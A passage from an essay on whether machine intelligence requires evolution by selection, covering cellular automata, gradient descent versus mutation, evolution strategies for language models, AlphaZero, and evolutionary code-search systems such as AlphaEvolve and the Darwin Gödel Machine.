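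Levin has since made a much larger claim, that a "latent space" of patterns outside the physical world helps to shape bodies and minds. In a 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Michael Levin*), he suggested that even mathematics is the behaviour of "a certain kind of being" that lives in such a space. In *Free Lunches*, a talk to philosophers, he describes the patterns as gifts from the Platonic space, after Plato's theory that perfect forms exist independently of physical things. On this view, some abilities appear once a suitable body or program exists, without evolution or engineers having to create them.

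*Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, replies that physical constraints explain the same evidence. It argues that the same patterns appear in different materials because similar constraints apply to them, and that mathematics describes these patterns without causing them. This seems right for the sorting lists, at least, because the rules and the starting order determine every swap, which leaves nothing for a separate realm to explain. But the dispute is mostly about where unselected abilities come from, and Levin could be wrong about that and still be right that they exist.

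Levin also has better evidence than the sorting lists. *Natural Induction* and *Evolution by natural induction* (2025), two papers he co-wrote, describe physical systems that learn without selection. For example, a network of springs might settle into a stable arrangement, get knocked out of it, and settle again. If the springs also stretch slightly to fit each arrangement, good arrangements gradually become easier to find. According to *Evolution by natural induction*, such systems can store several patterns, generalise from them and solve difficult problems with many conflicting constraints. *Evolution by natural induction* also suggests that natural selection may sometimes preserve adaptations that this process found first.

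This challenges the selection claim more seriously, because the system improves through its own history, without competing copies. But it improves at reducing the strain among its own parts. That helps an organism only if less strain also means better feeding, movement or survival, and something has to create that connection.

### Wolfram's cellular automata

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued for decades that very simple rules often produce very complicated behaviour. His favourite examples are cellular automata with a single row of coloured cells. Rule 30 turns a single black cell into a pattern so irregular that programmers have used it to generate random numbers. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. Nobody bred these rules, which are among the 256 simplest possible, and Wolfram found their behaviour by running them.

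Wolfram (2024), in *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, applies this idea to evolution. He uses automata with three colours, and asks for rules that make a pattern grow from a single coloured cell for as long as possible before dying out. Each rule is a table with 26 entries that can change, and each entry can change to either of two other colours, so 52 different mutations are possible at every step. The procedure is short:

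1. Start with a rule under which every pattern dies at once.
2. Change one randomly chosen entry in the table.
3. Keep the change if the pattern lives at least as long as before but still dies eventually. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat.

Different runs found patterns that lasted 107, 162 and 723 steps, many of them intricate. The lifetime stayed the same for long periods and then jumped. Many mutations in those periods had no visible effect, because a pattern may never use some entries in its table. In one case, eight of the 26 entries were unused, so 3^8, or 6,561, different rules produced the same pattern. These harmless mutations could add up until one more change made the pattern live longer. In 100 runs, the search never seemed to get permanently stuck.

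The program selects at step 3, where it discards changes that shorten the pattern's life or make it endless. Wolfram chose lifetime as the fitness function, so the selection is extrinsic. Only one rule survives each comparison, much as in Turing's plan for revising a child machine, so there is hardly a population. Arthur (2026) would still count a process like this as selection, because *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* treats Lewontin's conditions as a special case of a broader process that can work without reproduction or populations. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (Houghton, 2025) later used the same lifetime score with a population, which makes its model an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

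Wolfram also argues that selection contributes less to the complexity of the results than we might think. To test this, he ran every rule in some smaller families, as the Wolfram Institute's copy of the essay describes. One family had about two billion two-colour rules, of which some 75 million produced patterns that eventually died out. The longest-lived of these patterns were all complicated, so any search for the longest-lived patterns in this family has to end with complicated ones. Wolfram attributes this to "computational necessity" rather than accidents of history.

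That is a good argument about where the complexity comes from, but it doesn't show that selection is unnecessary. In the same family, the number of rules with a given lifetime is roughly inversely proportional to that lifetime to the power of 3.5, so a pattern that lasts twice as long is about eleven times as rare. The three-colour family has 3^26, or about 2.5 trillion, rules, far too many to try casually. Small changes that lead towards longer lifetimes seem to be common, but they aren't always available. In a family of 524,288 symmetrical rules, step-by-step selection could reach all but two of the 77 patterns that die out, because no series of acceptable single changes led to the other two.

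### Change without variation or selection

Wolfram kept selection and removed most of the population. In *An evolutionary process without variation and selection* (2021), the psychologist Liane Gabora and the mathematician Mike Steel kept a population but removed selection. Its members are identical and never compete, reproduce or die. Gabora and Steel meant their model to describe both the earliest life and human culture.

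Each member is a self-maintaining network. For example, a network could start with the raw materials A and B, combine them to make C with the help of D, and combine A and C to make D with the help of C. Once C and D are both present, each helps to make the other. In a model of culture, ideas take the place of chemicals.

One member then meets something new, triggering a reaction that creates a useful product. The product spreads to the other members, and one of them turns it into something better, which also spreads. If products spread much faster than new ones appear, everyone has the latest version before the next arrives, so the members stay practically identical. Sharing also allows longer chains of improvements. Gabora and Steel show that the number of versions leading to the most developed product grows at least as fast as the square root of the group's size, so a group 100 times as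 large produces roughly ten times as many. Without sharing, the number grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

The model's result depends on the assumption that each product is better than the last. In *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection*, Zachar, Máté and Számadó (2024) point out that nothing in the model makes this true. Suppose half of all new products raise efficiency by 1 percent and half lower it by 1 percent. If both kinds spread equally well, the group will on average be about as efficient after a hundred products as it was at the start. Zachar and colleagues compare the model to an infection that spreads through a population in which no one recovers. When they added decay and imperfect copying in their own simulation, improvements did not accumulate.

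Every member persists and none leaves extra offspring, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and all the change is in the transmission term. That term is positive only because Gabora and Steel assume it is.

Defenders of the model reply that a self-maintaining network has little room for parts that don't support it, and that the critics' simulation left such networks out. This may explain why a network persists, but a part can help a network persist without making it better at anything else. If the network does reject harmful parts, it is filtering them, which is part of what selection does elsewhere. The model therefore shows how acquired changes can persist and accumulate, but it assumes adaptation instead of producing it. It is more plausible for culture, where people can judge an idea before passing it on, but then their judgment explains the improvement.

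### Complex behaviour and competent behaviour

Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so it could run any intelligent program that an ordinary computer could run. But somebody would first have to find the starting row that encodes the program, and the rule doesn't help with that search. If the encoding took 1,000 cells, there would be 2^1000 possible rows, or about 10^301, and nearly all of them would produce intricate patterns that solve nothing.

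The sorting rules have the opposite limitation. They reliably do something useful, but only one thing. Zhang and colleagues mixed numbers that sorted upwards by the selection rule with numbers that sorted downwards by the bubble rule. The list settled at 42.5 percent sorted because neither rule included a way to detect the conflict or choose a common order. A programmer could fix this by reversing one comparison, but the rules have no mechanism for making that change themselves.

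A sorting program, like a pocket calculator, shows that not every useful ability comes from selection. But intelligence, by the working definition, also requires success in unfamiliar situations. To test for that, an experimenter would have to change the task and keep the rule the same. A list that could also find its way through a maze, or a long-lived automaton that could repair patterns it had never produced, would be much stronger evidence for Levin's view than a detour around a broken 4.

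## Neural networks trained by gradient descent

A neural network changes with experience, whereas a sorting rule applies the same fixed steps to every task and cannot adapt to a new one. Engineers can train a network by gradient descent, without evolving it by selection. If a network trained this way is intelligent, the simulation claim and the selection claim are both false.

A neural network is a calculation built from simple units called artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and one more adjustable number together, and passes the total through a fixed curve (Erden and Faltings, 2025, *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*). Large language models have billions of weights. These start at small random values, so an untrained model produces gibberish.

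### Following the slope

Training needs a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's output is. Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by *w*. A two-kilometre ride actually cost £6. If the loss is the square of the error, then

loss = (2*w* − 6)²

The slope of the loss, 4(2*w* − 6), gives the rate at which the loss changes as *w* increases. Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction:

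new *w* = *w* − *γ* × slope

where *γ*, the learning rate, controls the size of the step. With *γ* = 0.05 and a starting weight of 1, training goes like this:

| Step | *w* | Predicted fare | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | £2.00 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | £3.60 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | £4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.57 | £5.14 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

Each step closes 40 percent of the remaining distance to the right value, 3. The program calculates which way to change *w* instead of trying out several values and keeping the best.

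A larger network has a slope for every weight, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output and calculates them all together, using about twice the computation needed to run the network. Measuring them by nudging one weight at a time would take a billion tests for a billion weights. The loss is usually an average over many examples, so training finds values for the weights that suit the examples as a whole.

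Language models start by learning to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", a model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 10 percent, the loss is 2.3, and at 90 percent it is 0.1. Nobody has to supply the answers, because the text already contains them.

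Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for what it does. For example, it might write eight answers to a maths problem and get two right. Training then adjusts the weights to make those two answers more likely and the other six less likely. A widely used method called GRPO works this way, by comparing the answers in a group.

### One model, changed in place

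Gradient descent doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions. It trains one model, and each step overwrites that model's weights. The old version doesn't compete with the new one, and neither leaves offspring. When developers spread a training run over thousands of chips, the copies of the model on those chips have the same weights and pool their gradients, so they don't vary.

In the Price equation, a single model with a single successor has a relative fitness of 1, so the covariance term is zero and all the improvement is in the transmission term. The same was true of Gabora and Steel's networks. However, Gabora and Steel had to assume that each change was an improvement, whereas in gradient descent the slope makes improvement likely.

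*Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) describes deep learning as two nested evolutionary algorithms. In the outer loop, a researcher tries different settings. In the inner loop, the program calculates the slope of the error and adjusts the weights in the direction that should reduce it. The outer loop can involve selection between designs, but the inner loop has no rival candidates to select from, only feedback.

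Reinforcement learning comes closer to selection, because the model's answers vary and the more successful ones become more common. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, cites a proof that one model of reinforcement learning follows the replicator equation when its steps are very small. Biologists use this equation to describe competing types in a population, where each type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. If we treat an answer's probability as its share of a population, something like selection happens inside a single model. This is a borderline case, because the competition is among answers rather than models. The comparison also doesn't apply to learning from text, where the next word is already given.

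### Why blind mutation is slower

Suppose we mutate all the weights at random instead of calculating the gradient. The benefit of a small step depends on the cosine of the angle between the step and the best direction. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

With *n* weights, the best direction is one of *n* perpendicular directions. The squared cosines of the angles between a random step and these directions add up to 1, so on average each square is 1/*n*, and a typical cosine is about 1/√*n*. That is 0.1 for a hundred weights, 0.001 for a million and about 0.00003 for a billion. Half of all random steps go the wrong way, and with a billion weights, a typical one that goes the right way achieves about a thirty-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length.

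Testing more mutants helps little if we keep only the best one. The best of a thousand typically has a cosine of about 3.2/√*n*, which is only 0.0001 for a billion weights. The thousand tests also take several hundred times as much computation as calculating the gradient once.

This advantage depends on having a gradient to follow. An Avida program either performs EQU or doesn't, and it can't execute slightly more of an instruction, so there is no gradient. Selection still works there because it needs only a score for each candidate. Gradient descent also starts with a structure that somebody has chosen, whereas evolution can add new parts.

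### Evolution that follows the slope on average

Evolution with small mutations can resemble gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues studied a very simple form of evolution in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). At each step, they added a small random number to every weight of a single network and kept the mutant only if its loss was no higher. They proved that if the mutations are small enough, the average of many such runs follows the same path as a form of gradient descent.

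Mutations that go up the slope fail the test, and sideways changes cancel out when we average many runs, so the average movement is down the slope. If σ is the typical change to one weight, the average movement per step is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. In a second version, the program sometimes accepts a worse mutant, and the average again follows gradient descent.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on a network with 7,489 weights learning a sine curve. Individual runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 100 runs was almost the same network that gradient descent produced.

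The two methods still differ greatly in efficiency. A mutation of 7,489 weights has a typical length of 87σ (σ times the square root of 7,489), but on average it moves only 0.4σ down the slope. With a billion weights, that progress would be about 1/80,000 of the mutation's length.

I think this result is stronger evidence against the selection claim than for the idea that gradient descent is a form of evolution, because it suggests that selection on small mutations has no special creative power. If many small steps down a smooth slope lead to a solution, gradient descent can usually find it with much less computation. The proof doesn't cover large mutations, recombination or changes to a network's structure, so evolution might still find something different through those.

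### Evolution strategies

Researchers can also use a population to estimate the gradient. In the method called evolution strategies, a program makes *N* mutants of a parent model by adding random changes *ε*₁ to *ε*_N, multiplied by a small number σ. It measures each mutant's reward *R* and estimates the slope as

(1/(*N*σ)) × (*R*₁*ε*₁ + … + *R*_N*ε*_N)

Then it moves the parent in that direction and discards the mutants.

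In the taxi model, the reward can be defined as minus the loss. If *w* starts at 1 and σ = 0.1, the two mutants are 1.1 and 0.9. Their rewards are −14.44 and −17.64, so the estimate is (−14.44 + 17.64)/0.2 = 16. This is exactly the slope of the reward at *w* = 1, and the program computed it without calculus. With a billion weights, though, an accurate estimate requires a very large number of mutants.

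It was therefore surprising that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used only 30 mutants per step to improve language models with up to 8 billion weights. They say that earlier work used 10,000 or more for far smaller models, although another team says that one of those studies used at most 1,440. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

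| Model | Before | Best result with reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models tested, including these four, and usually needed less than a fifth as many training examples to match it. This is good evidence that the method works, but most of it comes from one kind of puzzle. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the method gives broader reasoning coverage than GRPO, but *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that it makes models lose abilities they already had.

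In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles. The team included Qiu and four co-authors from the earlier study. For most of the training, all 30 mutants were worse than their parent, but the parent kept getting better.

The taxi model shows how this can happen. Suppose *w* is 2.5, with a loss of 1, and the two mutants are at 4.5 and 0.5. Their losses are 9 and 25, so both are worse than the parent. But the mutant at 4.5 has the lower loss of the two, which suggests that *w* should increase. A small step to 2.7 reduces the loss to 0.36.

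Random mutations of a large model are all nearly the same length, so they all do about the same damage by going too far. The remaining differences in reward show which directions are better. Averaging the 30 mutants also reduces the sideways movement by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, without reducing the useful movement. When Dailey and colleagues instead took a small step toward the best mutant, the model still improved, but more slowly.

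Copying the best of those 30 mutants would have made the model worse. In nature, a population does not improve if all its mutants are worse than their parents. Evolution strategies are therefore another borderline case of selection, in which better variants have more influence but the algorithm uses the mutants mainly to find out where to move the parent.

Thirty mutants may be enough partly because the models had already gone through ordinary training. *Neural Thickets* (2026) holds that models specialised for various tasks are densely packed around a trained model's weights. If so, a random search that starts from those weights doesn't have to go far to find one. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, add that failures with very small populations can come from the way researchers calculate the reward. For instance, if an answer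 can only be right or wrong, two mutants may get the same score and provide no information.

Training a model from scratch this way is harder. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) did it with a small language model, using populations of up to 1,048,576. To make this practical, they built each mutation of a block of weights from two narrow strips of random numbers, so a block of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. According to a formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), this adds only about 0.4 percent to the variance of the estimate.

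The resulting model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by gradient descent. But the two models had different designs, and both were poor, since good language models need about one bit or less. Sarkar and colleagues also found that training from scratch required large populations. Evolution strategies may become a practical alternative to gradient descent, but the capable models they have improved so far had already been trained by gradient descent.

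### What trained networks can do

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, shows how far training has come. That month, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that the model scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent on the original version. OpenAI doesn't publish its full training method, but the leading language models whose methods are public all learned mainly by gradient descent.

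ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to the working definition of intelligence because it tests how a system handles unfamiliar situations. It consists of small interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that people can solve all of these environments. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, software that connects every developer's model to the test in the same way. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent.

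These results count against Jaeger and colleagues' view that algorithms can't work out what is relevant unless somebody has already defined the problem. Astra apparently worked out what was relevant in many cases without being given such a definition. Jaeger and colleagues could fairly reply that a designer still made each environment and gave it a goal to discover, because ordinary life is much less orderly.

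People disagree about whether this amounts to general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had general intelligence, and the newspaper *Expansión* reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the idea. Some of Astra's success also depends on its harness, the software that people wrote around it, which makes a large difference to the score. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

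Erden objects more generally that networks can't keep learning. When gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to suit a new task, it tends to destroy what they stored before. Developers can mix in old examples, but this becomes impractical as the examples pile up. A language model can also pick up a new task from its prompt, but Erden doesn't count this as real learning because the weights stay the same. Kumar and colleagues' disorganised picture networks suggest a related weakness.

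This is a serious limitation, but it doesn't mean that the models lack intelligence. A person who can't form lasting memories may still be able to solve a new problem. By the working definition, today's best models have a good deal of intelligence, even if they fall short of people in important ways. Evolution may turn out to be needed for the abilities they still lack, but so far the list of those abilities has been getting shorter without it.

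### Text written by evolved minds

The best argument that intelligent software still depends on evolution is that language models learn from text written by humans, whose intelligence evolved. That text contains explanations, arguments and solutions that people took thousands of years to work out. On this view, gradient descent mostly copied intelligence that evolution had already produced.

AlphaZero, a program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, is a partial test of this reply. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without any human games. Its neural network took a position as input, suggested moves and predicted the winner. A search program used these suggestions to explore possible continuations, and usually found better moves than the network's first choices. Gradient descent then trained the network to match the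 results of the search and the outcome of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

AlphaZero started with random moves. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs at the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost six.

AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version of AlphaZero, included a small amount of selection. A newly trained network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55 percent of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this contest and kept updating a single network, so competition between versions was evidently not essential.

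AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it is only a partial control because it plays board games. Board games have exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could produce unlimited practice games and score them perfectly. We don't have a comparable set of rules for the world in general. Language models have broader abilities but depend on human text, and no system has yet achieved broad intelligence without human data.

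The reply shows that we don't know whether gradient descent could produce general intelligence without intelligent beings to learn from. But this doesn't support the selection claim, which is about how the system itself was made. A child also learns language, arithmetic and much else from other people, and we don't conclude that the child's intelligence is merely a copy of theirs.

Vision provides some further evidence. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) reviews studies in which networks trained to recognise objects developed internal features similar enough to those in monkeys' brains to predict a substantial part of the activity in a monkey's visual cortex. These networks arrived at a similar solution without evolving, unlike crows and octopuses.

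Dittrich and Kinne think the similarity arises because any system with limited resources does best by compressing what it sees into features that stay useful when conditions change. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the networks and the monkeys had similar images, tasks and wiring. Neither explanation requires the networks to have evolved, though engineers borrowed some of the wiring from biology.

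### Choices made by researchers

Another reply is that selection takes place among designs. Researchers try many network structures and training settings, publish the ones that work, and build on each other's successes. The designs vary, some get copied more than others, and later designs resemble earlier ones, so the process meets Lewontin's conditions quite well. It also resembles Turing's plan for the child machine, with a large community instead of a single experimenter.

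This description of how the field works is fair, and it is the best support for the selection claim. But the selection is extrinsic, and the variation is far from blind, because researchers usually have a reason for what they try. Selection also determines very little of the finished model directly. Choosing the best of 1,000 designs provides about 10 bits of information (2^10 is 1,024), so a thousand such choices would provide about 10,000 bits. A model with a billion weights at 16 bits each stores 16 billion bits. Not all of those bits are useful knowledge, but nearly all of them come from training.

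A few bits can still matter a great deal, for example when they determine the choice of learning algorithm. Researchers found good designs partly by competition, but someone could have reached the same designs by reasoning and repeatedly revising one program. DeepMind used the same network design and nearly the same settings for all three of AlphaZero's games, so it didn't have to select a new design for each game. Companies also copy successful models and withdraw others, but they do this after the models are trained.

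### Selection among random weights

Erden argues that training itself involves selection. A large network starts with a wide variety of random weights, and he says gradient descent strengthens the patterns that happen to be useful and weakens the rest. He compares this to the developing brain, which grows more connections than it needs and then prunes many of them.

This idea has some experimental support. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large random network contains small subnetworks with lucky starting weights that can learn the task well on their own. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes subnetworks that perform well without any change to their weights. This is less surprising than it sounds because a network has so many possible subnetworks.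 There are about 10^29 ways to keep 50 connections out of 100, and real networks have millions of connections.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) tested whether training favours the better parts of a network. It treated each unit in the second-to-last layer as a small model and found that gradient descent gave larger weights to the units that predicted well.

Gradient descent seems to favour useful parts that are present by chance. This involves variation and a kind of sorting, but no reproduction or heredity, because a subnetwork that becomes stronger doesn't produce copies of itself. Arthur's broader definition of selection might include this process, but Lewontin's doesn't.

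Erden himself points out that the process has only one round. Gradient descent works on the variety present at the start and cannot create more without disturbing what the network has learned. In evolution, by contrast, each round of mutation builds on the last round's successes. Gradient descent also does more than choose between existing parts, since it can make a useless weight useful.

Researchers can also combine learning with real evolution. In *Double-Scoring* (2026), an evolutionary algorithm selects the rules for generating a network's random weights, and a separate procedure then quickly finds a good subnetwork for the task. Evolution shapes the starting point and learning fits the network to the task, which may be closer to what happens in animals.

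### What evolution designed

A calculation by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) helps show what evolution contributed to human intelligence. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Identifying one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

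Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome can't contain a finished adult brain, so it has to contain rules for growing one, and much of the detail must come from development and experience. Evolution therefore can't have set every connection in the brain, the way training does in a language model. A language model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, almost 20 times as much as the genome.

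Zador emphasises how much animals can do with little or no learning. A spider, for example, can hunt soon after hatching. The rules in the genome evidently produce useful circuits as well as the ability to learn. Zador thinks that AI researchers should pay more attention to innate structure.

In *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes two ways to build an intelligent system. An automated search like evolution can design the learning algorithm, or people can write the algorithm themselves and then run it. Byrnes expects the second approach to succeed first. In later writing, he compares the genome to the code of a machine-learning program, and a lifetime of learning to the training run. On this analogy, engineers have to replace evolution's work on the learning algorithm, and they can do that by programming.

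In *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed a prediction that AI systems would suddenly become far more capable, as humans did compared with other apes. Pope pointed out that a brain learns constantly during its lifetime, but very little of what it learns gets into the genome. If a brain adjusted its connections once a second, it would make about 600 million adjustments in a twenty-year generation, while evolution adjusted the genome once. Until people could teach each other, most of what they learned was lost when they died. Gradient descent improves the learned content directly and keeps it, which may partly explain why training needs so much less computation than evolution is estimated to have used.

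These analogies seem right about present-day AI. A programmer can write the core of a program that trains a language model in a few hundred lines, not counting the standard software it relies on, and nobody had to evolve those lines in a simulated world. If Byrnes is right, people who think intelligence requires selection would have to claim that only evolution can find a good enough learning algorithm. The success of hand-written algorithms makes this hard to believe.

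Evolution may still have produced a better learning algorithm than gradient descent. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison isn't exact, because children also learn by seeing, touching and moving. But if intelligence is defined as Chollet defines it, by how efficiently a system learns, people probably still have a large advantage, and some of it likely comes from what evolution built into the brain. Engineers have made up for this with far more data, and they may yet find more efficient learning algorithms.

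## Evolution reintroduced: AlphaEvolve, self-modifying agents and the dispute over evolvable AI

Evolutionary search may help engineers find those better algorithms, now that it no longer has to rely on blind mutation. A language model that has learned to program can propose changes, and an automatic test can pick out the good ones. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how the system works and what it has found.

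### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats a loop:

1. Pick a parent from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
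3. Ask a language model for a change to the parent. It replies with blocks of code to remove and blocks to put in their place.
4. Apply the change to make a child program.
5. Score the child. Easy tests can come first, so that obvious failures don't take up time on the expensive ones.
6. Add the child to the database with its scores.

The database uses ideas from MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind, and from "island" methods, which let several populations develop mostly separately. Two models write the changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many ideas quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributes a better one.

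AlphaEvolve meets Lewontin's conditions. Its programs differ, a child usually keeps much of its parent's code, and programs with good scores are more likely to become parents. The selection is extrinsic because the user writes the scoring function.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids, of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications.

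Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement in its setting for 56 years. The setting matters because some earlier methods also use fewer than 49 multiplications but don't extend to larger matrices. The new method does, and the saving grows with matrix size. To multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, a program applies the method at five nested levels, which takes 48^5 multiplications, about 10 percent fewer than the 49^5 that Strassen's method needs.

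AlphaEvolve found the method indirectly, by evolving a program that uses gradient descent to search for such methods. It started with a standard version of the program, and 15 mutations made it much better by changing its starting values, its loss function and the way it took each step. The lineages that reached EQU in Avida needed many more steps, but a single mutation in AlphaEvolve can add dozens of lines of code that work together.

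Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent and beat it in about 20 percent. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

Google uses some of the results. One is a rule for assigning jobs to computers in its data centres, where a machine can run out of processor time while its memory sits idle. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine a score of

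−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would use half of each resource scores −3. One on which it would use 90 percent of the processor capacity and 10 percent of the memory scores about −10.1, so the rule avoids leaving behind memory that no other job can use. According to Novikov and colleagues, this recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources on average. Another result made part of the calculation for training Gemini 23 percent faster and cut the total training time by 1 percent, so Gemini slightly sped up its own training.

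### What the evolutionary part adds

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to find out which ones matter. Without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time and was never given its earlier successes. This worsened results on both matrix multiplication and the touching spheres problem. Removing the background information from the prompt also worsened results on both problems. Using only a small language model worsened results on matrix multiplication, the only problem on which the team tested this change. Each result is an average over three runs.

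So evolution helps, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because removing evolution removed both the population and the ability to build on earlier work. An engineer who kept revising a single program would also build on earlier work, without a population. The result therefore supports the feedback claim more clearly than the selection claim.

Other teams have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's own software. Researchers still dispute how much the evolutionary machinery contributes. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) calls for researchers to rethink how they evaluate these searches, and it cites "Simple baselines are competitive with code evolution".

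### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs its users care about, but it improves itself only indirectly. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test of whether the rewrite helps.

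Their system evolves coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with an ordinary program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Only the ordinary program evolved. The language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work, stayed the same throughout. The experiment began with one simple agent and repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to be chosen, and having many children already makes it less likely, but every agent has some chance.
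2. Have the parent study the records of its own test results and propose an improvement to itself.
3. Have the parent make that change in its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Put the child in the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The main benchmarks were SWE-bench, which consists of faults in real software, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages.

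| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during evolution | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
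| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agents' improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and picking the best. These changes mostly carried over to other models and tasks, so they weren't specific to one test. But the best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 percent on the tasks used to select it and 30.7 percent on the full set, so some of its success was probably luck, as with the winner of Dennett's coin-tossing tournament.

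In February 2026 OpenAI said that the version of SWE-bench Zhang and colleagues used no longer measured coding ability well, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This gives more reason to doubt the absolute scores than the improvement, since the first and last agents used the same model.

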